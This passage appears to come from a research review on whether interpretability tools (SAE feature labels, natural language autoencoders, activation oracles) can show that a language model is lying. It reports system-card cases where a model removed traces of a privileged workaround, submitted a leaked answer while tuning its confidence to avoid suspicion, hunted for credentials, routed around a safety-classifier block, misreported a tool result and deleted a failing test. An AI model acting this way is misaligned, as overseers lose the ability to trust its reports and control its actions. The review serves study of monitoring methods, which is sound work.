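- Features for backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active while it composed the plan.
- An activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in free text, produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic warns that such descriptions can include invented details.
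- There was no steering evidence. Anthropic reports no experiment that changed the concealment or manipulation features to see whether the model would still have removed the traces.

A reader with only the transcript would probably already suspect a cover-up. The transcript does not establish the motive for the cleanup, and the labels are supposed to show it.

The features are evidence of a dishonest motive only if they fire less often when the motive is honest. Suppose a feature fires in 90% of dishonest cleanups and 80% of honest cleanups of similar code. If the two motives were equally likely beforehand, seeing the feature fire should raise the probability of dishonesty from 50% to only 53%. If it fired in 5% of honest cleanups, the probability should rise to about 95%. Anthropic gives no such figures. The rate for honest cleanups could well be high, because code that gains extra privileges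 and then deletes itself looks like malware whatever its purpose. Anthropic could test this by giving the model the same job, permitting the workaround, telling it to leave the files clean, and checking whether the features still fire.

The verbalizer's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the verbalizer reads the same activations as the SAE. If the code makes the model represent malware, both methods will probably detect that.

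### A leaked answer

In the other cover-up, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked figure without mentioning the leak. It also widened its confidence interval, writing in its reasoning that it should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features labeled as avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation fired at this point. The labels were probably right, but they added little because the model had already written down its motive.

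Anthropic also took the timing as a sign that the leak was an accident. No concerning features were active while the model wrote the search, but features for cheating and for having privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared. A change like this within a single transcript is better evidence than an isolated firing, because it shows that the features weren't active throughout. But the content of the transcript also changed. Before the leak, it contained little that would activate a feature for the topic of cheating.

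The features' failure to fire during the search is weaker evidence than their firing afterwards. Tian and colleagues found features that missed half or more of the texts resembling their own passages. In another case in the same card, the model deleted a test file that its own changes had caused to fail. The verbalizer repeatedly described concern about a grader, yet the researchers found no SAE feature for grader awareness. Anthropic attributed this to limitations of its SAEs, which may be too small to have learned such a feature. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that a feature's failure to fire is evidence only when the feature is known to work. In the leaked-answer case, this is true at best of the features that fired later in the same transcript.

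When the model reasoned that its actions had been unintentional, features labeled with theft rationalization and "just following orders" were active. Anthropic took this to suggest that the model regarded the explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. That inference goes further than the evidence allows, because a feature that responds to people making excuses could fire on honest excuses as well as dishonest ones. Anthropic had itself concluded that the search was probably an accident, so the model's explanation was probably true, at least of how it got the answer.

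### Features that can promote or prevent an act

Even an accurate label does not show whether the feature makes a behavior more or less likely. Anthropic found this in a steering experiment on a transcript in which the model lacked the credentials to finish a job and searched for them in places it should not have. A feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" had fired periodically throughout the transcript. The researchers changed the feature's strength, had the model continue from the transcript many times, and counted how often it kept searching.

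When they turned the feature down, the model pursued the task by ordinary means and didn't consider the search. Turning it up strongly also sharply reduced the searching, but because the model often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused to go on. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the misbehavior more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths.

Anthropic calls this a dual role. It believes such a feature carries both the content of a forbidden act and a negative connotation. At low strength, the feature makes the act more salient and therefore more likely, while at high strength the negative connotation triggers refusal. As support, Anthropic reports that the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature are all negative and agitated, with "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged" at the top. The cosine similarity is only 0.13, where 1 means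 the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, but two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually be much closer to 0.

If deception features behave in the same way, a strong firing could precede either a lie or a refusal to lie. A feature that fired just before a misleading answer might even have been making that answer less likely. A firing would therefore be unreliable evidence of intent. A steering test at only one strength could also get the direction of the effect wrong.

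This result has limits. Anthropic observed the pattern repeatedly while studying features that correlate with overeager, deceptive or rule-breaking actions, but the example it presents in detail concerns unsafe code. Steering may also push a feature well beyond the strengths it reaches on its own, and the refusals would then be weak evidence of how the feature normally behaves.

Another experiment shows that a direction's name can be a poor guide to its effect. The researchers steered the model along many directions, including SAE features whose interpretations seemed relevant, to see which ones changed how often it took destructive actions, such as deleting files that nobody had asked it to delete. The directions with reliable effects were for positive emotions, negative emotions and careful personality traits. Steering toward "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more common,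 while steering toward frustration and paranoia made them rarer, apparently because the model deliberated more. Anthropic calls the emotion results somewhat unexpected.

The effect of steering an individual feature also often changed during post-training, so a result from one snapshot may not hold for the next. The SAE came from a single snapshot, but the researchers analyzed several early versions of the model.

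### From a firing to awareness

Anthropic uses stronger language in its summary than in its analysis of individual cases.

| Part of the card | What Anthropic concludes |
|---|---|
| Opening highlights, on three concealment incidents | The early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive" |
| Key findings | The model "often recognizes transgressive actions as such while taking them" |
| Analysis of the search for credentials | There is no clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong, but it had some awareness that they might be unsafe |
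| Analysis of a blocked permission setting | The features track that the model is getting around a check, but not that it thinks this is wrong |

The blocked setting appears to be one of the three incidents in the opening highlights. A safety classifier had stopped the model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, and the model agreed that the block was right. It then planned to leave the setting out and have the user add it at launch. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violation fired as it wrote this plan. But the verbalizer's descriptions, which included the phrase "deferring the flag to the user is the right call", suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features were compatible with this reading. A reader of only the highlights would believe that the features had shown awareness of deception in all three incidents.

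The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* accurately reports that Anthropic's tools surfaced features related to concealment and strategic manipulation. Several blogs and newsletters went further than the findings, writing that the model knew what it was doing or that the analysis had confirmed what its behavior implied. The opening highlights partly supported these claims, but the blogs and newsletters left out the more cautious analysis of the individual cases. One also claimed that the model's visible reasoning had been clean, although in the leaked-answer case the model had written that it wanted to avoid suspicion.

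Failure-First, a site about AI failures, stated that SAE features had revealed private awareness of safety violations in 29% of test transcripts. In the card, 29% is the share of transcripts from the main behavioral tests in which the model privately considered that it might be undergoing a test. Anthropic studied this with the verbalizer and with probes trained on contrasting prompts, not with SAE features. A model can suspect a test without breaking any rule, so the figure doesn't show that the model was aware of safety violations.

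### Later system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) describes the same procedure for flagging transcripts, again with a threshold at the 99th percentile. Features related to distress flagged transcripts in which the model kept switching between answers. Features for cheating and for evaluation awareness flagged transcripts in which it built its solution around a narrow test case.

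Anthropic also worked in the opposite direction, starting from transcripts it had already flagged for bad behavior. It gave an investigator based on Claude the strength of each SAE feature at each token, the passages that activated the feature most, and a description of the feature. This time Anthropic states that the descriptions came from Claude. It instructed the investigator to look for places where the model's internal representations were inconsistent with its stated reasoning.

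The most notable pattern was what Anthropic calls knowing dishonesty, in which the activations indicated that the model knew its output was incorrect. Anthropic adds that the dishonesty was not necessarily strategic. In one example, a user asked the model to describe an image that wasn't there, and the model made up a description. A "missing attachment" feature fired during the model's reasoning, but the reasoning never acknowledged that the image was missing. In another, a "not legitimate" feature fired as the model gave up a correct claim because the user objected.

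The missing-attachment example is more convincing than most of the cases in the Mythos Preview card. Its label names a concrete fact, and someone could easily test it by attaching an image, repeating the request and checking that the feature stays inactive. If it does, the model represented that the image was missing but described it anyway. That would not show that the representation helped produce the false description, since the model may have failed to use it. The "not legitimate" example is much weaker because the label doesn't specify what was illegitimate, which could equally have been the model's new answer or the user's objection.

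Neither of these features has a label about deception. The evidence of dishonesty is that what the model wrote conflicts with a feature about the facts. This approach avoids the ambiguity between deception as a topic and deception as an act, but it still depends on the label being right.

The investigation has two weaknesses. Claude both wrote the descriptions and interpreted them, as in the pipelines where one model checks its own labels. The investigator was also told to look for inconsistencies in transcripts that had already raised concern, and it might find apparent inconsistencies in ordinary, honest transcripts too. Anthropic gives no error rate for the investigation or the flagging.

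By July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 had moved its analyses of model internals to a part headed "Reliability of this assessment", which also includes a check for whether the model deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous capabilities.

### What outsiders cannot test

These reports are worth taking seriously. Anthropic has transcripts of its staff using the model for real work, which academic groups could not reproduce with a party game. It can rerun the model from just before a destructive action and steer it. It also has snapshots from different stages of training. Much of what it published reflects badly on its model, so it had little reason to exaggerate the misbehavior. However, it does have an interest in showing that its monitoring methods work, and it presents the flagged transcripts partly as evidence of that.

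Only the developer can check the labels. Researchers discovered the failures of labels in Gemma, Llama and GPT-2 because anyone can run those models, with their SAEs, on new text. Outsiders can't do this with Claude's features. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they had withheld Claude 3 Sonnet's size and left the units off some plots because the model was proprietary, for safety and competitive reasons. Most outsiders can't even use Mythos Preview to see whether it repeats the behavior.

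The poor results for open models may not apply to Anthropic's SAEs and labels, which could be considerably better than those on Neuronpedia or could have the same faults. The printed passages can show that "strategic manipulation" is a fair name for a feature's strongest examples, but only Anthropic can measure how often the feature fires on honest work. It could publish that rate, along with the number of flagged transcripts it discarded as fiction or reading, without releasing the model or the SAE.

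## When one language model describes another's activations in free text

The activation verbalizer that described a cleanup by Mythos Preview as avoiding detection is half of a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which needs no feature labels. An NLA writes a new description, several sentences long, for each activation, whereas an SAE feature keeps the same label wherever it fires. Where an SAE feature might be labeled "deception and betrayal", an NLA could write that the assistant knows the phone isn't waterproof and is avoiding the customer's question.

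A free-text description of an activation is much closer than a feature label to what an investigator wants to know, but it is harder to test. A label predicts where a feature will fire across millions of passages, so anyone who can run the model can look for passages where that prediction fails. A free-text description covers only one activation at one token, so there may be no other case to compare it with.

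### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the target model:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe an activation, with the activation itself inserted in place of one token's embedding. It writes four or five short passages.
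2. The reconstructor reads those passages, without seeing the activation or the original text, and computes an activation from them.

Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the real activation, $z$ the description, and $R(z)$ the activation that the reconstructor computes from it. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - R(z) \rVert^2\right]$$

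The reconstructor learns from this loss directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher when the error is smaller. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2\right]}$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The Claude NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the rebuilt activations lack between a fifth and two-fifths of the variance. Each NLA also reads only one layer. If a description doesn't mention deception, the model may still represent it in the part that the description leaves out, or at another layer.

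This training can't start with plain copies of the target model, because a model that has never been given an activation in place of a word writes nonsense about it. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the end of each snippet. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This step alone brought the fraction of variance explained to about 0.3 or 0.4.

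Opus 4.5 had only the text, so its summaries were guesses about another model's thinking. The verbalizer learned from those guesses how to describe thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

### What earns a good score

The loss compares two lists of numbers and doesn't depend on whether the description is true, or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some verbalizers ended up writing garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers penalize the verbalizer for drifting from the style of the summaries, which keeps the English fluent but doesn't make it accurate.

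Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains what the activation does. In one of their examples, the first part links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second says that the model has chosen to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. Replacing the second with a false explanation, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as it changed the rebuilt activation. A false explanation that barely changed the rebuilt activation would therefore score about as well as the true one.

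Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a released natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The test used the NLA's reconstructor, which rebuilds an activation from a description, to see which of two descriptions gave a reconstruction closer to the real activation. The NLA's own description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other conversations. Against copies of itself with a single claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright", it did so only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval, from 47% to 73%, includes chance. Changing one claim increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

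The 60.2% is hard to interpret, however, because Denamganaï assumes that the NLA's own description is true. When the original claim was false, the test compared two false claims, and a preference for either would not be evidence of truth.

### False claims about the text

That assumption is doubtful because NLAs often confabulate, meaning that they invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 check the descriptions against it. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Some kinds of claim were more trustworthy than others:

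- Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA got the subject right but named a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the passage didn't mention.
- Claims that recurred were more often true. The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim in the final description also appeared in the earlier ones.
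- Deleting a true claim from a description hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. This held on average, but the results for individual texts were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim.

Deleting a false claim also harmed the reconstruction more if the claim was related to the text than if it was unrelated. Šekrst and Geld point out that we would expect this if the reconstructor rewards closeness to the subject rather than truth.

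A false detail can still help the reconstructor. One independent researcher trained an NLA for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters and found that the text didn't support about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the NLA's descriptions. Yet replacing these details with others of the same kind reduced the fraction of variance explained by 0.219, compared with 0.072 for rewriting the topics and styles. If a text is about Mike and the description has James, the reconstructor can presumably still work out that a man's name belongs there.

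*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check with a judge from another developer, DeepSeek. For the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. The descriptions were still informative enough that DeepSeek's model, given only a description, could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

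When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas the rate stayed flat in the Claude study. The studies used different models and judges, and either difference could explain this. "Unsupported" is also broader than "false". A correct statement about what the model expects to come next might count as unsupported because the text so far can't confirm it.

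### Attempts to reduce confabulation

Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, which instead adds noise to the activation and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help a second model remove the noise. They intend this to reward information that helps tell possible activations apart but that the original loss can miss. The table shows the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or failed to support.

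| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | New NLA, original reward | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | none released | 81.3 | 72.8 |

This is a clear improvement, but most claims still lack support.

The researcher with the 27-billion-parameter model took a simpler approach and added a fact check to the reward, measuring the share of names and numbers in the description that also occur in the text. Over 800 training steps, that share rose from 12% to 42%, with no loss in reconstruction. However, this works only for claims that a program can look up in the text, so it can't check a claim that the model meant to mislead.

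### The claims that matter most here

All of these error rates are for claims about the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results don't cover claims about what the model thinks, which they could not check. For judging deception, this gap matters more than any of the measured rates.

Suppose an NLA describes the sales assistant like this: the customer is asking about water, the product sheet rules it out, and the assistant is hiding this to close the sale. An investigator can check the first two claims against the transcript without an NLA. Only the claim about hiding would be new, and nobody has measured how often such claims are right. They could be more or less reliable than claims about names and dates. If replacing "trademark" with "copyright" in a description barely changes the reconstructor's output, replacing the claim about hiding with a claim that the assistant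 misunderstood the sheet might not change it much either.

The advice to trust themes and repeated claims isn't enough to distinguish a model that is deceiving from one that is discussing deception. In a conversation about fraud, deception is a theme, and the NLA may well mention it at many tokens while the assistant gives honest advice to a victim. The repetition would then be good evidence that the conversation concerns deception, which an investigator already knows.

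Steering a model with an edited description can test a claim about what it was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that offered a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. They edited the NLA's description so that even numbers brought a penalty, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered in a random direction, which is good evidence that the state affected its choice. Šekrst and Geld object that the state may not have been a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions could respond in the same way. The behavior was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

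### The misreported tool call

Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one test, a user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its system prompt instructed it to report results accurately. The number was right, but a user would have wrongly believed that the tool had produced it.

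The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that instead of the tool. They also referred to deception and awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model gave the misreported answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering a discrepancy, not planning to deceive.

They checked the arithmetic part of this account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and they outweighed a feature for "ends in 92" at the tool's result. This supports the account of where 491 came from but doesn't settle whether the model was deceptive, because a model could prefer its own answer and also knowingly omit the tool's.

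The case for an innocent reading therefore rests on the lack of earlier references, which is weak evidence because an NLA leaves out so much. In another test, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the descriptions of the neighboring tokens didn't mention suspicion. Deception also doesn't require a plan, because deceptive cognition could occur at a single token. The researchers could have looked for deception by removing its representation and seeing whether the model then mentioned 492, but they don't report doing so.

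Still, their reading is more careful than a search of the descriptions for the word "deception". That search would have flagged this transcript, and a reader might have taken the flag as proof of a lie.

### Testing a claim without ground truth

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues faced the same problem with test awareness, because nobody can look up whether a model suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They changed conditions that should make this suspicion more or less likely, and checked whether the NLA's descriptions changed accordingly.

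For each transcript they took descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's response, and counted the transcript as aware if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of them. They compared three pairs of conditions:

- **Tests and real use.** More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language announcement, the figure was 26% for a set of coding problems but under 1% for conversations with users who had agreed to share their data.
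- **Steering.** In six evaluations, the researchers steered the model toward or away from a representation of being tested. The measure rose and fell as predicted in all six.
- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed the same in all of them, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The three results together are fairly good evidence that the NLA picks up something that differs between tests and real use. The percentages are less informative, because if the 50 descriptions were independent, a grader that flagged only 0.6% of them would mark 26% of transcripts as aware. The researchers acknowledge that the number of tokens was arbitrary and recommend the measure only for comparing conditions.

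Šekrst and Geld argue that the tests don't check the most important part of the descriptions, the claim that the model believes it is being tested. A state that represented a prompt's artificial style or a benchmark's format would also be more common in evaluations and rarer after a realistic rewrite. Steering partly answers this objection because it leaves the prompt unchanged. But the researchers derived the steering direction from a prompt stating that the model was being tested, so the direction may represent the topic of testing as well as any belief.

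The same approach would be harder to apply to deception. Researchers can easily collect evaluations and real conversations, and they know which is which. But they would have to know which answers were dishonest before they could collect a developer's transcripts of honest and dishonest answers.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers questions about activations instead of describing them unprompted. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples with known answers. The training tasks were answering questions about the instructions a model had received, judging whether a text had some property, and predicting neighboring words. An investigator can ask the oracle directly whether the model under study believes its own answer is false.

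The drawback is that the question suggests an answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low, because they were not trained to express uncertainty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewording shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When they asked one why a model had answered a question about electronic locks as it did, the oracle gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names. Because the question can influence the answer, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment" with the two options in both orders.

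Researchers have since tried to make oracles more reliable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* (2026) cites a test in which about half the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also cites a method that samples several answers to the same question and keeps only those that agree often enough. This should remove random guesses but not mistakes the oracle makes every time.

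A less obvious problem is text inversion, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes as an obstacle to evaluating oracles. An oracle may recover the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. If it recovered the product sheet and the assistant's reply about the phone, it could infer a lie as any reader of the transcript would. Its answer would seem to describe the model's internal state but would provide no evidence beyond the transcript.

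### Copies judging copies

When a description, a judge and an auditor all indicate deception, their agreement is convincing only if they could have made different mistakes. Suppose a verbalizer wrongly describes 20 of 100 honest answers as lies, and a judge accepts one wrong description in five. The judge would accept 4 of those 20 descriptions if its mistakes were unrelated to the verbalizer's, but all 20 if it made the same mistakes as the verbalizer.

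In the Claude study, related models filled nearly every role. The verbalizer and the reconstructor began as copies of the target, Opus 4.5 wrote the starting summaries, and Haiku 4.5 judged the claims. Models from different companies can also miss the same problems, as when Claude and Gemini gave matching labels to features that failed in Serbian. DeepSeek's model is a more independent judge of whether a text supports a claim, but it can't judge what the target was thinking any better than Haiku can. It would be worse if the models involved were untrustworthy. In April 2025, researchers reported that labeling models can produce misleading labels that still score well.

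One reason to use a copy of the target model anyway is that, in work cited by Karvonen and colleagues, models explained their own computations better than a different model could. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a verbalizer might report honestly even when its target would not, because its reward depends on encoding the activation fully. This is plausible but unproven, and the same reward also allows invented details.

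The verbalizer's origin also affects how to interpret one of the method's best results. Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in a reward model, the system that scores its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that another Claude model, tasked with finding this motive, succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. But the researchers built the NLA from the altered model, so, as they acknowledge, its weights already contained some knowledge of the flaws. The verbalizer may have drawn the motive from knowledge in its weights instead of from the activation. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to find the motive, but it makes the result much weaker evidence that the model was representing the motive at a particular token.

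Experiments with secret words avoid this problem. Researchers train a model to give hints about a word without saying it, then read its activations with a tool built from the original model, which never learned the secret. Karvonen and colleagues recovered the word in 21% of cases with an oracle, versus 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLA descriptions of twelve such models included the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave NLAs the difference between the altered model's activations and the original's, and recovered the word for most of the altered models.

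These are the strongest results for free-text methods, because the correct answer is known with certainty and the describing model could not have had access to it in advance. However, a hidden word is much easier to recover than the reason for hiding it, and none of these experiments tested whether a description gives the correct reason.

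## How a deception label can be checked before it is relied on

None of the studies described so far tested a deception-labeled feature thoroughly enough to show that a model had lied. The necessary tests exist, but most come from work on other subjects, such as mathematical reasoning. An investigator with access to the target model and its SAE could run them in the order below. Together they have to support four claims: that the label fits the text that activates the feature, that the feature responds to the model's own lying, that it does so reliably, and that it helps produce the falsehood.

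| Check | Which claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Fix the feature, label and threshold before opening the disputed output | None directly, but the error rates from the other checks mean little without it |
| Have a person and a second model describe the feature afresh | The label fits the text |
| Count firings on lies, honest errors and truthful text | The feature responds to the model's own lying, and reliably |
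| Write inputs designed to refute the label | The label fits the text, and the feature responds to lying instead of to words that go with it |
| Steer the feature, with random features as controls | The feature helps produce the falsehood |
| Repeat with a second SAE | None directly, but it shows whether the feature is an accident of training |
| Report the deception-labeled features that stayed silent | The features are reliable as a group |

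### Choosing the feature first

An investigator who has already seen which features fired on a disputed answer can usually find one with a damning label. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an SAE has 100 features with labels about deception, and that each fires on 2% of honest outputs, independently of the others. The chance that at least one fires on an honest output is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87$$

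The investigator would therefore find at least one "deception" feature firing on about 87% of honest answers, compared with 2% if they had chosen a single feature in advance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) addresses the same problem with knockoffs, a statistical method for limiting the share of false discoveries when researchers select from many candidates.

A written plan should name the SAE, the feature's index number, its label, the tokens to examine and the activation strength that counts as firing. It should also name the result that would count against the label, which is easy to get wrong. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) proposes a five-stage method for studying features: state the hypotheses in advance, extract candidate features, test them by intervention, test them on changed inputs, and measure how they perform as monitors. Munigety, an independent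 researcher, tried the method on GPT-2 small, but no result could have refuted one of the advance hypotheses, which was that the features might be necessary for the task, contribute to it, or merely correlate with it.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses a stricter rule for an unrelated task. Its title claim would stand only if the SAE significantly beat a random set of features, of the same size and similar sparsity, in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. For a deception feature, the plan could include a rule that the label fails if the feature fires more than half as often on truthful text about deception as on lies.

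### Describing the feature again

A person and a second labeling model should each read passages where the feature fires and describe the feature without seeing its existing label. Seeing the label can sway a reader, as seems to have happened with one expert in the DECODE sessions. The passages should range from the strongest firings to the weakest that the plan counts as a firing, because labels tend to fit weak firings less well.

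A second model that works from the same passages may well repeat the first one's mistakes, as Claude and Gemini did with the features that failed in Serbian. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more independent source of labels. The method inserts a feature's direction into a language model's internal representations and trains the model's later layers to describe it. Once trained, the model needs no passages and can describe features from SAEs it never saw in training. It could still have learned errors from the descriptions used to train it, so its agreement with the old label would be helpful but not decisive.

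### Counting when the feature fires

The main check is to measure the feature's activation on text that the investigator already knows to be honest or deceptive. This text needs to include lies the model tells to gain something, lies it tells on instruction, honest errors, truthful statements, and truthful text about deception.

The hard part is telling lies from honest errors. *Telling FIBS* describes a method that uses multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers first asked each question in a neutral setting and kept it only if the model gave the same answer ten times out of ten. They then added a hint that pressed the model toward a different answer, and sampled up to 16 responses. This produced an honest and a deceptive answer to each of 197 to 601 questions per model. A similar method could collect honest errors by using questions that the model consistently gets wrong without being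 pressed to.

Instructed lies are easier to collect but can give misleading results. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses a pair of prompts that tell the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, each followed by the same sentence about the blue whale. One prompt contains the word "deceptive", and a feature that responds to the topic of deception might fire on that word alone. The study also tests its detectors on ten other data sets covering several types of deception, and a test of a deception feature should be similarly varied.

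Suppose that the counts came out as follows. These numbers are invented.

| Kind of text | Firings per 100 | A firing favors a lie by | Silence counts against a lie by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 60 | | |
| Honest errors | 15 | 4 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| Truthful text about deception | 40 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

Each ratio in the third column is the firing rate on lies divided by the firing rate on the alternative. If an investigator initially thought the sales assistant was as likely to have lied about the waterproof phone as to have misread the product sheet, the feature firing would raise the probability of a lie from 50% to 80%. If the equally likely alternative were that the text concerned deception, the same firing would raise it only to 60%. The ratios are also quite uncertain with a hundred examples of each kind. The 95% interval is about 2.4 to 6.6 for the ratio of 4 and about 1.1 to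 2.0 for the ratio of 1.5.

The ratio of 4 applies only if the test errors resemble the disputed answer. If the customer had just asked whether the shop was running a scam, the investigator would also need to collect honest errors from conversations about scams as the right comparison, and the feature might fire on 40% or more of those.

The share of deception a classifier catches also depends heavily on its threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested classifiers on the activations of a small open model as it read transcripts of Gemini acting as an agent. The classifier for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, out of a possible 1. It caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%. Investigators obscure this difference if they report only the AUROC or choose the threshold after seeing the disputed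 output.

Also, one of those rates is per turn and the other is per transcript, and a long honest transcript has more chances of a false alarm than a single turn. An investigator should therefore measure hits and false alarms over the same length of text.

### Trying to refute the label

The best published template for this step is a study of reasoning. Researchers had reported SAE features that fired much more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text, and called them reasoning features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to disprove that interpretation in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML.

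They had a theoretical reason to doubt it. Reasoning varies endlessly in wording and content, but certain words, such as "wait", keep appearing in it. Suppose that an activation contains a fixed cue of size $a$, plus varied content of size $b$ spread over $n$ directions. In their simplified model of an SAE with sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the cue keeps a strength of $\max(a - \lambda/2,\, 0)$, while the expected squared size of what survives from the varied content is at most

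$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

With $a = b = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $n = 100$, the cue keeps three-quarters of its strength, and at most 1.4% of the varied content remains. Real SAEs are more complicated, but lies vary at least as much as reasoning does, and they may have their own stock phrases. For example, one feature in the model trained to conceal its objective tracked praise before a deflection.

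Ma and colleagues ran experiments on 22 configurations of model, layer and data. For each, they selected up to 100 of the features that differed most between reasoning text and general web text, then tested those features in two stages.

The first test, token injection, inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into web text that contained no reasoning. In the 14 main configurations, this at least slightly raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the features. In the other eight, the range was 43 to 96%. This way of counting favors the hypothesis, because it includes weak effects and uses each feature's strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the main configurations, 23 to 66% of the features showed large effects.

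A second stage tested up to 20 features per configuration, sampled from those that hadn't responded to inserted words. Gemini 3 Pro proposed what each feature detected and wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and it counted only if the activation reached at least half the feature's maximum on the original reasoning passages. The second was a paraphrase of a reasoning passage that should not activate the feature, and it counted only if the activation stayed below a twentieth of that maximum. After up to ten attempts, Gemini classified the feature using all the evidence.

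None of the 248 features in the main experiments was classified as a genuine reasoning feature, nor were any of the 117 from three further models. Many of the features responded to opening phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal tone of a textbook.

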